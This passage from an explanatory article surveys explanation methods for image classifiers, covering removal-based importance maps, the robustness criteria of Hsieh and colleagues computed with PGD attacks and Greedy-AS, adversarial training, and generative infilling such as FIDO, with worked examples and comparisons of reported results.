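# Explaining image classifiers by searching for small changes that alter their decisions: adversarial attacks, generative models and their reliability

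## Measuring importance by how easily a change alters the decision

An image classifier is a program that takes an image, as an array of pixel values, and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes such as "sheep" or "cow". The class with the highest score is its decision. Most image classifiers are neural networks, whose many numerical weights are learned from labelled pictures. An engineer can read every weight and still not know why the network classified a particular photograph as "cow". Explanation methods are meant to help answer that question, and many of them produce an importance map, which scores each pixel or region by how much it matters to the decision.

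Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a typical case in *RISE*, in which ResNet50, a widely used network, found a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The importance map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and the researchers suspected that the training pictures had contained few black sheep.

A map like this is clear only if "matters" is clearly defined. By the usual, counterfactual definition, a region matters if the classifier's output would have been different without it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing explanation methods all work by simulating the removal of parts of the input. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which model behaviour they analyse, and how they turn the results into a score for each part. They share the reasoning of John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike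 except in one circumstance and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance.

### Removing pixels

The simplest version dates from 2013. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". This procedure is now known as occlusion. In the notation of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a patch p of an image x has the importance f(x) − f(P_p(x)), where f is the class score and P_p(x) is the same image with the patch set to a replacement value. (The literature also calls this a reference or baseline value.)

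A pixel cannot be removed from an image without being replaced. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) considered three replacements: a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the region. They then used gradients, which measure how the score responds to a slight change in each part of the mask, to search for the smallest mask that made the class score drop sharply. The search sometimes lowered the score by creating artifacts instead of hiding the object. In one picture, with a constant colour as the replacement, the mask left a pole untouched and created sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky. In another, with all three replacements applied together, it created swirls along the rim of a cup. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by shifting the mask at random and forcing it to be coarse and smooth, and they preferred blur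 because it creates fewer sharp contrasts.

Removal also became the standard way to grade importance maps. Petsiuk and colleagues defined two scores. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability as pixels are removed in order of claimed importance. A good map makes the probability fall steeply, so a smaller area is better. The insertion score is the same measure when pixels are added to an empty canvas in that order, so a larger area is better. Neither score requires a human to mark where the object is. This is an advantage because a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, and a test that compares the map with a box drawn around the car would give a lower score to a map that correctly includes the road.

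Both scores still need a replacement value, and Petsiuk and colleagues chose a different one for each. They used a blurred canvas for insertion because pixels added to a plain canvas can form misleading outlines (an oval patch may look like a balloon). For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

### The bias towards pixels that differ from the replacement

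*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) gives two theorems about the problem that arises when a pixel already has the replacement value. Theorem A.1 covers several well-known explanation methods that compute the importance of pixel i as (x_i − x′_i) multiplied by another quantity, where x_i is the pixel's value and x′_i the replacement value. These include layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which adds up the classifier's gradients along a straight path from a reference image to the real one. If x_i equals x′_i, these methods give the pixel zero importance. Theorem A.4 covers the deletion and insertion scores. Deleting a pixel that already has the replacement value leaves the image unchanged, so it cannot improve the deletion score, and the same holds for insertion.

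So when the replacement colour is black, an explanation that correctly marks a dark-coloured dog gets little credit. The problem is clearer with handwritten digits, which are white strokes on black. Hsieh and colleagues show a "1" in their slides and circle a black area that, if turned white, could make the digit a "7". The image is a "1" partly because that area is empty, but no method that paints pixels black can reveal this.

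Choosing another replacement colour only changes which pixels are denied credit. Many classifiers receive images from which the average colour of the training data has been subtracted, as in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), so a value of zero means grey. Blurring does nothing to a region that is already out of focus. Averaging over many replacement values reduces the bias, although Hsieh and colleagues expect pixels close to the typical replacement to still receive less credit. Few pixels in photographs match the replacement exactly, so the bias usually reduces a pixel's credit rather than removing it entirely.

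The choice of replacement value can change how explanation methods rank. Hsieh and colleagues ranked nine methods on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using each of several replacement values. Integrated gradients, which they ran with black as its reference, ranked first on insertion when the test also used black, but fifth when it used white. On deletion, leave-one-out, which blacks out one pixel at a time, fell from second place to last, behind a random ordering of the pixels.

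Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same instability for ResNet50 with more than 15 methods and over 2,000 photographs, and proved that it arises even in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the output of such a model by the weight times the pixel value, so the best map under the deletion score ranks pixels by that product. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output on average by half the weight, whatever the pixel's value, so the best map then ranks pixels by weight alone. The "best" explanation for the same model and image therefore depends on how the tester changes the pixels.

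Insertion rankings looked steadier in Picard and colleagues' experiments, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything the network had met in training. They also fed networks images made entirely of replacement values, and for most choices of value the networks confidently named a class. A patch that looks empty to a person evidently still carries information for the classifier. Medical images add a difficulty because the pattern that matters may be faint. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) describes a map that by construction contained no false attributions, yet did not reliably rank among the best on such tests. The researchers stopped treating the tests as a meaningful measure in their setting.

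### The smallest change that alters the decision

The proposal of Hsieh and colleagues is to give up removal and ask how small a change would be enough. Let x be an image to which the classifier assigns class y, and let S be some set of its pixels. A perturbation δ is a list of amounts to add to the pixels. Among all perturbations that leave every pixel outside S untouched and make the classifier choose a class other than y, take the smallest. Its size is Robustness-S:

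Robustness-S = the minimum of ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y and δ is zero outside S.

The bars stand for a norm, a measure of overall size. In their experiments, Hsieh and colleagues use the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. When S contains every pixel, the quantity is the norm of the smallest adversarial perturbation. This is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, the border in the space of images where the decision switches.

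An explanation splits the pixels into a relevant set S_r and its complement. Two assumptions connect this split to the definition. If the important pixels stay fixed, changes to the others should have little influence on the decision; if only the important pixels may change, even small changes should overturn it. Each assumption yields a criterion:

- Robustness-S_r is the size of the smallest decision-changing perturbation inside the relevant set. Lower is better.
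- Robustness of the complement is the size of the smallest decision-changing perturbation outside the relevant set. Higher is better.

Loosely, a low value on the first criterion indicates that the relevant pixels are necessary for the decision, and a high value on the second indicates that they are sufficient. Neither criterion uses a replacement value for pixels. A black pixel can become lighter and a white one darker, so the criteria can be used to identify places where the absence of a stroke matters.

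A targeted variant requires a particular new class t, replacing the condition f(x + δ) ≠ y with f(x + δ) = t. It explains why an image is a "7" and not, say, a "9". For one such "7", Hsieh and colleagues found that the important pixels were at the upper left when the target was "9", where a stroke would close the loop, and at the lower right when the target was "2", where a horizontal stroke would form the foot.

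Most importance maps rank pixels without setting a cutoff between relevant and irrelevant ones. Hsieh and colleagues therefore treat the top 5% of pixels as the relevant set, then the top 10%, and so on up to 45%, and plot the robustness value at each step. They score the ranking by the area under this curve, which should be small for Robustness-S_r and large for Robustness of the complement. On MNIST, the plain gradient of the classifier scored 91.72 on Robustness-S_r, clearly better than the 193.75 for a random ranking. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, leave-one-out scored 58.46, slightly worse than the random ranking's 56.11. We can't tell from the score alone whether leave-one-out is a poor guide to photographs or the criterion measures something different from what leave-one-out measures.

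Hsieh and colleagues also argue that a good result on their criteria should roughly carry over to insertion and deletion, because an adversarial perturbation is the worst case of all perturbations, including painting over pixels. But a high Robustness of the complement only rules out decision changes by perturbations smaller than that value. Painting half an image grey is usually a far larger change, so the criterion doesn't guarantee that the decision will stay the same.

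### A worked example

For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. Suppose the classifier takes three pixels as input and assigns class A whenever 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 12x₃ is positive. If the sum is 26 for a certain image, the margin is 26, which is the amount by which a perturbation must lower the sum to reach the boundary.

A perturbation confined to S does this most efficiently if it changes each pixel in S in proportion to its weight, in the direction that lowers the sum. (This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) A perturbation of L2 size ε then lowers the sum by ε‖w_S‖, where ‖w_S‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in S. Setting ε‖w_S‖ equal to 26 gives

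Robustness-S = 26 / ‖w_S‖.

For pixel 3 alone, this is 26/12, or 2.17. Pixels 1 and 2 together have ‖w_S‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, which gives 26/5 = 5.2. All three have ‖w_S‖ = √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13, which gives 26/13 = 2. The table lists every possible relevant set.

| Relevant set S_r | Robustness-S_r (lower is better) | Robustness of the complement (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| pixel 1 | 8.67 | 2.06 |
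| pixel 2 | 6.50 | 2.10 |
| pixel 3 | 2.17 | 5.20 |
| pixels 1 and 2 | 5.20 | 2.17 |
| pixels 1 and 3 | 2.10 | 6.50 |
| pixels 2 and 3 | 2.06 | 8.67 |
| all three | 2.00 | no pixels left to change |

Under both criteria, the best single pixel is pixel 3 and the best pair is pixels 2 and 3. With no limit on size, the whole image is always best, so any search for the best set needs a cap on the number of pixels. Pixel 3 alone comes within a tenth of the value for the whole image, while pixels 1 and 2 together remain far from it.

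The two criteria agree here because the squared weights inside and outside S always add up to 169, so a set that takes more of the total leaves less for its complement. They can disagree when the classifier is not linear. Suppose a classifier reports a dog if at least one of two pixels is brighter than 0.5, and both are at 0.9. If pixel 1 is chosen as the relevant set, the robustness of the complement is perfect, because no change to pixel 2 can alter the decision while pixel 1 stays bright. But Robustness-S_r is the worst possible, because changing pixel 1 alone cannot alter the decision either. If the classifier instead requires both pixels to be bright, darkening either one by 0.4 alters the decision, so pixel 1 scores well on Robustness-S_r and poorly on the robustness of the complement. Both criteria are therefore needed to tell whether a pixel is sufficient for the decision, as in the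 first case, or necessary for it, as in the second.

The linear example also shows how much this approach differs from removal. If brightness is measured so that mid-grey is 0, and the image has the values 2, 5 and 0, the sum is 6 + 20 + 0 = 26, as before. Painting the pixels grey one at a time lowers the sum by 6, 20 and 0. Removal therefore ranks pixel 2 first and gives pixel 3 no importance, while the robustness criteria rank pixel 3 first.

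The removal answer is defensible, because pixel 3 contributed nothing to the margin of 26, even though a small change to it would have the largest effect. Fong and Vedaldi had objected to plain gradient maps on this ground. For a linear classifier, the gradient equals the weights whatever the image, so it doesn't show what mattered in a particular image. The robustness ranking of a linear classifier's pixels is also the same for every image, because the image affects only the margin. In a neural network, the gradient varies from image to image, which weakens the objection, though Fong and Vedaldi thought some of it remained. Readers of an importance map need to know whether it shows what each pixel's present value contributed, which removal measures, or how exposed the decision is to a change in that pixel, which the robustness criteria measure.

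### Why exact answers are out of reach

A division solved the linear case, but neural networks are harder to handle because of the units they are built from. A common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. If we fixed which units pass their input and which output zero, the whole network would reduce to a linear function that standard methods could handle. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ such patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

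In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that no method can avoid this explosion in general unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of statements can be made true or false so that every condition in a list is met, where each condition requires at least one of three statements to hold. They showed how to turn any such list into a ReLU network that has an input producing a specified output exactly when all the conditions can be met together. A fast method for answering such questions about networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast, along with many other problems that have no known efficient algorithm. Problems at least as hard as 3-SAT are called NP-hard.

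Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm finds the exact minimum adversarial perturbation for every network. For the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, they also proved that under the same assumption no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of roughly ln n for a network of n neurons. These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be easier, but they report that checking a single example on a network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons could take a few hours.

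Choosing the best relevant set is also difficult. If an image consists of 100 regions and the explanation may include ten, there are about 17 trillion candidate sets, each with its own minimum to compute. Hsieh and colleagues therefore use two heuristics, an adversarial attack to estimate each minimum and a step-by-step selection procedure, Greedy-AS, to assemble the set. The true minimum can be no larger than any decision-changing perturbation the attack finds, so the robustness values they report are upper bounds, though the attack doesn't show how far they lie above the true minima.

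### Another meaning of robustness

The word "robustness" has a second meaning in this literature. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) calls an explanation method robust if its explanations stay the same, or nearly so, when the input changes slightly, when someone retrains or replaces the model, or when the user picks different settings for the method. In the surveyed tests that change the input, the classifier's prediction must stay the same, or almost the same, while the researcher checks whether the explanation changes. Robustness-S_r instead concerns a change in the decision itself.

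A method can do well on the robustness criteria and still give unstable explanations. Hsieh and colleagues measured stability on MNIST, on a scale from 0 (the named pixels never change) to 1 (they can change completely). Greedy-AS led every other method on the robustness criteria but scored 0.61 on this scale, and only the random ranking was less stable, at 0.85. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the instability may come from the classifier, whose decision boundary Greedy-AS follows closely. A stable method is not necessarily a good one, since a method that named the same pixels for every image would score a perfect 0. From here on, "robustness" refers to the distance to a changed decision.

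Researchers disagree about what should replace the exact minimum, which is unavailable for large networks. Some attack the classifier directly, following its gradients to a small perturbation that changes the decision, and treat the pixels responsible for that change as the important ones. Others hold that only realistic changes are informative and use a generative model to produce them, for instance by infilling a masked region with content that suits the rest of the picture. A third group distrusts any search that may miss a smaller change and uses verification, which computes bounds that hold for every perturbation in a given set but requires much more computation.

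## The case for attacking the classifier directly

People who attack the classifier directly want the explanation to depend on as little else as possible. Removing a pixel requires a replacement value, and infilling requires a generative model. Hsieh and colleagues object that such a model brings its own bias and may not exist for every kind of data. An attack needs only the image, the classifier and a way to measure the size of a change.

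Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, give a similar reason for working directly on the pixels. They want the classifier itself to have learned which changes are meaningful, rather than have a generative model impose them. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, also avoid any auxiliary model, so that the altered images reflect only the classifier's behaviour.

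Hsieh and colleagues checked that their explanations depend on the classifier by replacing the weights of its last layer with random numbers. This should change the explanation, so a low correlation between the pixel rankings before and after is good. Greedy-AS, their selection procedure, had a correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.30 for the plain gradient and 0.49 for leave-one-out. Two methods that remove pixels had slightly lower correlations than Greedy-AS.

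### Projected gradient descent

The attack they use is projected gradient descent (PGD). It works with a loss, a number that rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the image's original class. The user sets a radius ε, which limits the size of the perturbation, and a step size α. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, this shows whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and how quickly.
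3. Move the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the total perturbation is now larger than ε, replace it with the nearest one that is within the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then check whether the decision has changed.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round as

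x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t))),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and Π the projection. They limit the L-infinity norm, so every pixel moves by α, up or down, and the projection clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. With the L2 norm, which Hsieh and colleagues use, the usual version takes a step of length α along the gradient itself and shrinks any perturbation that is longer than ε. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step because the gradient of a neural network changes as the image changes.

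Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were nearly the same each time, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, although they couldn't rule out isolated, much stronger perturbations. The perturbations PGD found were far apart, often at nearly right angles to one another. This is a problem for explanations that name the pixels a single attack changed most, since another run might change different pixels and be just as effective.

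Hsieh and colleagues confine PGD to a set of pixels S by resetting the perturbation to zero outside S at every step. Each run either finds a decision-changing perturbation within radius ε or fails. Robustness-S is a distance, so they use binary search to find the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds. They try a smaller radius after a success and a larger one after a failure, halving the remaining interval each time.

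The linear classifier from the earlier worked example shows how the search converges. Its margin is 26, and a perturbation of size ε confined to pixels 1 and 2 lowers the sum by 5ε. A radius of 8 lowers the sum by 40, which changes the decision, but a radius of 4 lowers it by only 20, which does not. The next radii tested are 6 (success), 5 (failure) and 5.5 (success), and the search converges to the exact answer of 5.2.

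### Choosing the pixels

Once the distance can be estimated for any set of pixels, the next step is to choose a good set. Hsieh and colleagues first consider a simple procedure called Greedy. It starts with an empty relevant set, tries adding each pixel in turn, and keeps the one that gives the best distance (the smallest for Robustness-S_r, the largest for the robustness of the complement). It repeats this until the set is full.

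Greedy scores each pixel only by what it adds to the pixels already chosen, so it can miss pixels that alter the decision only when changed together. The earlier classifier outputs "dog" if pixel 1 or pixel 2 is brighter than 0.5, and both are at 0.9. Suppose the image also has a third pixel with no influence. Changing any single pixel leaves the decision the same, so at its first step Greedy cannot distinguish pixels 1 and 2 from the irrelevant one, and it may well choose the irrelevant one.

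Greedy-AS (the letters stand for "aggregation score") judges a pixel by its average effect across many random groups. One step runs as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random subsets of the pixels not yet chosen.
2. Add each subset to the chosen set, and estimate the resulting distance with PGD and binary search.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the distance from membership. Each unchosen pixel has a variable equal to 1 if the pixel is in the subset and 0 if it isn't.
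4. Move the 5% of pixels with the best coefficients into the chosen set. For Robustness-S_r, these are the lowest coefficients, because they belong to the pixels that shorten the distance most.

The procedure repeats these steps until the set is large enough. If the regression used every possible subset, each coefficient in the first round would equal the pixel's Banzhaf value, which is the average change in distance when the pixel joins a group, with all groups of the other pixels counted equally. John Banzhaf used this quantity in the 1960s to measure a voter's power under weighted voting. In later rounds, the same holds for the remaining pixels, with the chosen ones always present.

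In the example of the dog, suppose the search records a distance of 2 whenever it finds no perturbation that changes the decision. Only groups that contain both pixel 1 and pixel 2 allow a change, and darkening both pixels by 0.4 has an L2 size of 0.57. Adding pixel 1 to a group that already contains pixel 2 therefore lowers the distance by 1.43, while adding it to any other group leaves the distance at 2. Half of the groups it can join contain pixel 2, so its Banzhaf value is about −0.72. Pixel 2 has the same value and pixel 3 has a value of zero, so Greedy-AS correctly picks pixels 1 and 2.

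The regression can determine at most 5,000 coefficients from 5,000 subsets, but an ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has about 50,000 pixels. Unless the user groups the pixels into regions, many different sets of coefficients fit the sampled distances equally well.

### What it costs

Each round of Greedy-AS requires 5,000 distance estimates. Ranking the top 45% of an image in portions of 5% takes nine rounds, or 45,000 estimates. Each estimate requires one attack for each radius in the binary search, and each attack takes 100 gradient steps. If the search covers ten radii, a single explanation requires 450,000 attacks and 45 million gradient computations.

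In *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) put the number of attacks per explanation at over 50,000 and regard this as a severe obstacle to practical use. Their figure fits the stated settings if an "attack" means one complete distance estimate, since ten rounds would need exactly 50,000. If each radius counts as a separate attack, the true number is several times larger.

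Two teams have timed Greedy-AS. The table gives the average time for one explanation.

| Data set | Hsieh and colleagues | Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | not timed | 9.2 seconds |
| ImageNet | 135.8 seconds | about 30 minutes |

The correct ImageNet figure from Fel and colleagues is 180,056 seconds for 100 explanations. The main table of their preprint gives 18,005, which is missing the last digit. The preprint's appendix and the main table of the published version, *Don't Lie to Me* (2023), both give the full number.

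The teams' settings differ too much for a direct comparison. Hsieh and colleagues timed only the selection of the top 20% of pixels. Fel and colleagues drew 1,000 subsets per round instead of 5,000, added 10% of the pixels at a time, and used other networks and another graphics card. But the 135.8 seconds is still hard to reconcile with the settings that Hsieh and colleagues describe. Four rounds of 5,000 subsets, with 100 gradient steps per subset, require two million gradient computations, not counting any repeats for the binary search. That is nearly 15,000 a second, far more than their graphics card could perform on any standard ResNet. They must have computed fewer gradients in the timed runs, perhaps by stopping successful attacks early or drawing fewer subsets. The half-hour that Fel and colleagues measured is probably a better guide to how long a full ranking of a photograph's pixels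 takes.

Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *FIMAP*, avoid a separate search for each image by training a neural network to output the perturbation in one pass. They first train a surrogate, a second network that imitates the classifier, because the classifier may not provide gradients. They then train the perturbation network on two goals at once: the perturbed image should make the surrogate choose the opposite class, and the perturbation should be small. Written out, it minimises

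−log s(x + g(x)) + λ‖g(x)‖²,

where g(x) is the perturbation, s the probability that the surrogate gives to the opposite class, and λ the weight on smallness.

They tried this on handwritten 3s and 8s with a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, which would give PGD no gradient to follow. The surrogate agreed with the forest on 98.3% of test images, and the perturbation network flipped the label on 97.5%. It turned 8s into 3s by erasing part of the strokes on the left, and 3s into 8s by partly filling the gaps. On a simple data set with only two features, the network took 53.5 seconds to train and then about a hundredth of a second to produce 2,000 explanations. LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model around each example, took 214 seconds for the same 2,000.

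This method is faster but lacks the main advantage of direct attacks. The perturbation follows the surrogate's decision boundary, which may differ from the classifier's, and it isn't refined for the individual image. Testing it on the real classifier would show whether it changes the decision, but not whether a smaller perturbation would also do so.

### How well the search scores

Hsieh and colleagues compared Greedy-AS with other methods on 100 random images from MNIST and 100 from ImageNet. To see which part of the procedure matters, they also ran two reduced versions, plain Greedy and a "one-step Banzhaf" version that fits the regression once and ranks all the pixels by its coefficients. The table gives the areas under the robustness curves for these versions and some of the other methods. The "nearest counterfactual" row is for a method that searches for a close input of another class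 that differs in few pixels.

| Method | MNIST, Robustness-S_r (lower is better) | MNIST, complement (higher is better) | ImageNet, Robustness-S_r (lower is better) | ImageNet, complement (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 |
| One-step Banzhaf | 83.59 | 86.37 | 47.07 | 24.54 |
| Greedy | 171.56 | 83.57 | 58.45 | 21.16 |
| Plain gradient | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
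| Integrated gradients | 91.97 | 85.98 | 46.28 | 26.01 |
| Nearest counterfactual | 102.81 | 69.88 | 46.10 | 27.12 |
| Leave-one-out | 104.38 | 74.14 | 58.46 | 22.29 |
| Random ranking | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 |

Greedy-AS has the best score in every column. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because they designed it to optimise these scores. Fel and colleagues add that Greedy-AS is guided by the same attack, PGD, that is used to measure the result, which favours it over methods that never used PGD. In their tests, Greedy-AS again had the best Robustness-S_r on all three data sets, so the ranking at least doesn't depend on one team's networks.

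The reduced versions show how much the interactions between pixels matter. On MNIST, plain Greedy scores 171.56 on Robustness-S_r, not far from a random ranking, and a single regression lowers this to 83.59. Repeating the regression barely improves that score, to 82.81, but raises the robustness of the complement from 86.37 to 98.01. On ImageNet, repeating the regression matters for both criteria. Plain Greedy does worse than a random ranking on Robustness-S_r, and one-step Banzhaf does worse than the plain gradient on both criteria.

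On ImageNet, the plain gradient scores 45.53 and Greedy-AS 43.97, a difference that is not statistically significant. The same holds for the nearest counterfactual. In the timings of Hsieh and colleagues, the gradient takes 0.024 seconds and Greedy-AS more than 5,000 times as long. Greedy-AS is clearly ahead on the robustness of the complement, so its extra computation mostly helps to find pixels that are sufficient for the decision.

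### Asking about a particular alternative

For a targeted explanation, PGD lowers the loss for the target class instead of raising the loss for the original one. The rest of Greedy-AS stays the same. The distance to the target class is at least the distance to the nearest class other than the original, and it may be much larger.

In the previous section's example of changing a handwritten "7" into a "9", the attack can close the loop with a small perturbation if the subset of pixels includes the upper left. Without that area, it needs a larger perturbation or fails, so the regression gives the upper-left pixels the lowest coefficients.

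Other explanation methods respond less to the choice of target. Hsieh and colleagues asked why an image of a "2" was not classified as a "0", and then why it was not classified as a "7". For the "7", their own explanation shifted to a stroke at the lower left, whose removal would leave something like a "7", while the map from layer-wise relevance propagation hardly changed. They compared only a few images, but the result is consistent with how the methods work, since only the attack has to change the classifier's decision to the named class.

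### The objection that the changes are noise

The smallest perturbation that changes an ordinary network's decision is usually invisible. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) notes that attacks and counterfactual explanations both aim to change the decision, but that attacks on ordinary classifiers produce imperceptible noise. In one demonstration by Augustin and colleagues, an attack quickly made an ordinary network very confident in the target class, yet the image showed only fine-grained noise and no feature of that class. One of their ordinary networks classified 96.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to zero when an attacker could add perturbations of L2 size up to 0.5.

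Greedy-AS shows the reader a set of pixels but never the perturbation, so the problem is easy to overlook. But its regression uses distances to such noise, and Hsieh and colleagues ran it on ordinary networks. They accept that it favours the regions most vulnerable to attack but reply that these regions may still be meaningful. In their pictures, the map for a Maltese dog concentrates on the face, and the maps are generally more compact than those of other methods. Fel and colleagues, using a different network, found the Greedy-AS maps noisier than their own. Both judgements are weak evidence, because a map can look sensible to a person without matching what the classifier relies on.

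A defender of direct attacks can also accept that the resulting changes look like noise. If the classifier really changes its decision because of a pattern that nobody can see, then that pattern is an accurate explanation, and an engineer should want to know about it. Boreiko and colleagues make a similar argument about disappointing images from their own method, which they blame on the imperfect classifier. The argument about accuracy is sound, but such an explanation gives a person little to act on, because someone who asks why a photograph counts as a cougar learns only that the classifier is fragile.

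### Classifiers that resist attack

The more practical reply is to change the classifier. In adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues developed with PGD, the training program attacks each batch of images and then adjusts the network to classify the attacked images correctly. Invisible noise no longer changes the network's decision, at least within the radius used in training. Larger perturbations can still change it, but they tend to contain recognisable features of the new class.

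Augustin et al. and Boreiko et al. use this property to produce counterfactual images. They fix a maximum size for the perturbation and search within that limit for the image to which the classifier gives the highest confidence in the target class. Robustness-S looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, whereas this approach allows a larger change so that the features can appear.

The size of the attacks used in training affects how convincing the images are. Boreiko and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks of different sizes. A radius of 0.1 was too small to produce convincing images, radii from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar results, and a radius of 1.0 produced more artifacts. Augustin and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks can also be highly confident about images that belong to none of their classes. Their remedy, RATIO, also trains the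 network on unrelated images, for which it must spread its confidence evenly over all classes, even under attack. The network's confidence in a class then tends to rise only after features of that class have appeared.

The choice of norm also affects how the changes look. Boreiko and colleagues found that an L2 limit spreads changes over the whole picture, including the background, while an L1 limit concentrates them in a few pixels with unnatural colours. They chose an intermediate norm, L1.5, which adds up the changes raised to the power 1.5. Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged altered versions of 94 images. They found meaningful features of the target class in 63.1% of the L1.5 images and 64.0% of the L2 images, but considered only 38.2% and 33.8% realistic, respectively.

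The images can still expose faults in the classifier. When Boreiko and colleagues altered a picture of a coral reef towards "tiger shark", a shark appeared, but when they altered it towards "white shark", they got a grid. Many training pictures of white sharks showed parts of the cages that protect divers, and the classifier had learned to treat the bars as evidence of the shark.

Robust classifiers are usually less accurate than ordinary ones. The ImageNet classifier that Boreiko and colleagues explain is right 57.5% of the time, against 76.0% for an ordinary ResNet50. On CIFAR-10 the loss can be small, as the version of RATIO with the weaker training attack reached 93.5%, against 96.2% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the corresponding figures were 74.4% and 81.5%. Anyone who already uses an ordinary network would have to replace it to get explanations of this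 kind. *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (2020) objects to this loss of performance and to the extra computation, and reports that under suitable conditions perturbations show salient visual features without robust training. If that held widely, the restriction to robust classifiers would be less serious.

Another way around the restriction is to use a robust classifier to find possible faults and then test for them in an ordinary one. Boreiko and colleagues did this after text-like marks kept appearing in images altered towards "Granny Smith", the apple. They inspected the class's 1,300 training pictures and found watermarks in 90, of which 53 came from the picture agency iStockphoto. When they added that watermark to the test images, precision (the share of images labelled "Granny Smith" that really showed one) fell from 61.1% to 43.8% for the robust classifier and from 90.3% to 53.2%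 for the ordinary ResNet50. The procedure finds only faults that the two networks share, so it can't reveal patterns that an ordinary network may rely on but adversarial training removes.

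## The case for replacing regions with plausible content

An attack can set pixels to any values within its limit, and occlusion paints them grey. Few of the resulting images resemble the classifier's training data. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) regard a classifier's behaviour on such images as ill-defined and any explanation that relies on it as unsatisfactory. They ask instead how the decision would change if a region contained something else that could plausibly be there.

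Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, show a photograph that a ResNet50 network classified as a freight car with probability 0.832. When they greyed out parts of the background and left the car in view, the probability fell to 0.003, but when a generative model filled the same parts with plausible scenery, it was 0.898. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, deleted or blurred random pixels, and networks of two different designs changed their decisions although most of the content was still visible. A falling score can therefore mean that the edit removed evidence, or only that it made the image look unnatural.

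A classifier returns a definite output for every array of pixels, so "ill-defined" is too strong. But its training didn't teach it to respond sensibly to a half-grey photograph. Anyone worried about attacks still needs to know how it responds to such images, but Chang and colleagues write for people who want to know how it handles ordinary pictures.

Their question has a precise form. Let r be a region, x_r its pixels and x_∖r the rest of the image. The probability of class c when the region is hidden is

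p(c | x_∖r) = the average of p(c | x_∖r, x̂_r) over the plausible contents x̂_r.

Nobody knows the true distribution of plausible contents, so a generative model supplies samples. Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues did this in 2017, one patch at a time. Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO ("fill in the dropout"), searches for all the relevant pixels together, so it can find separate regions that matter jointly.

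### What FIDO searches for

FIDO can pursue either of two goals, which Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal formulated in 2017:

- The smallest deletion region is the smallest region whose replacement makes the class score low.
- The smallest supporting region is the smallest region that keeps the class score high when everything else is replaced.

A deletion region is roughly necessary for the decision, and a supporting region is roughly sufficient, as with the two robustness criteria. But "smallest" here means the fewest pixels, not the smallest change, because the generative model supplies the new content.

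A mask z assigns each pixel a 1 if it stays and a 0 if the generative model replaces it. With x̂ for the model's proposal, the infilled image is

φ(x, z) = z · x + (1 − z) · x̂, computed pixel by pixel.

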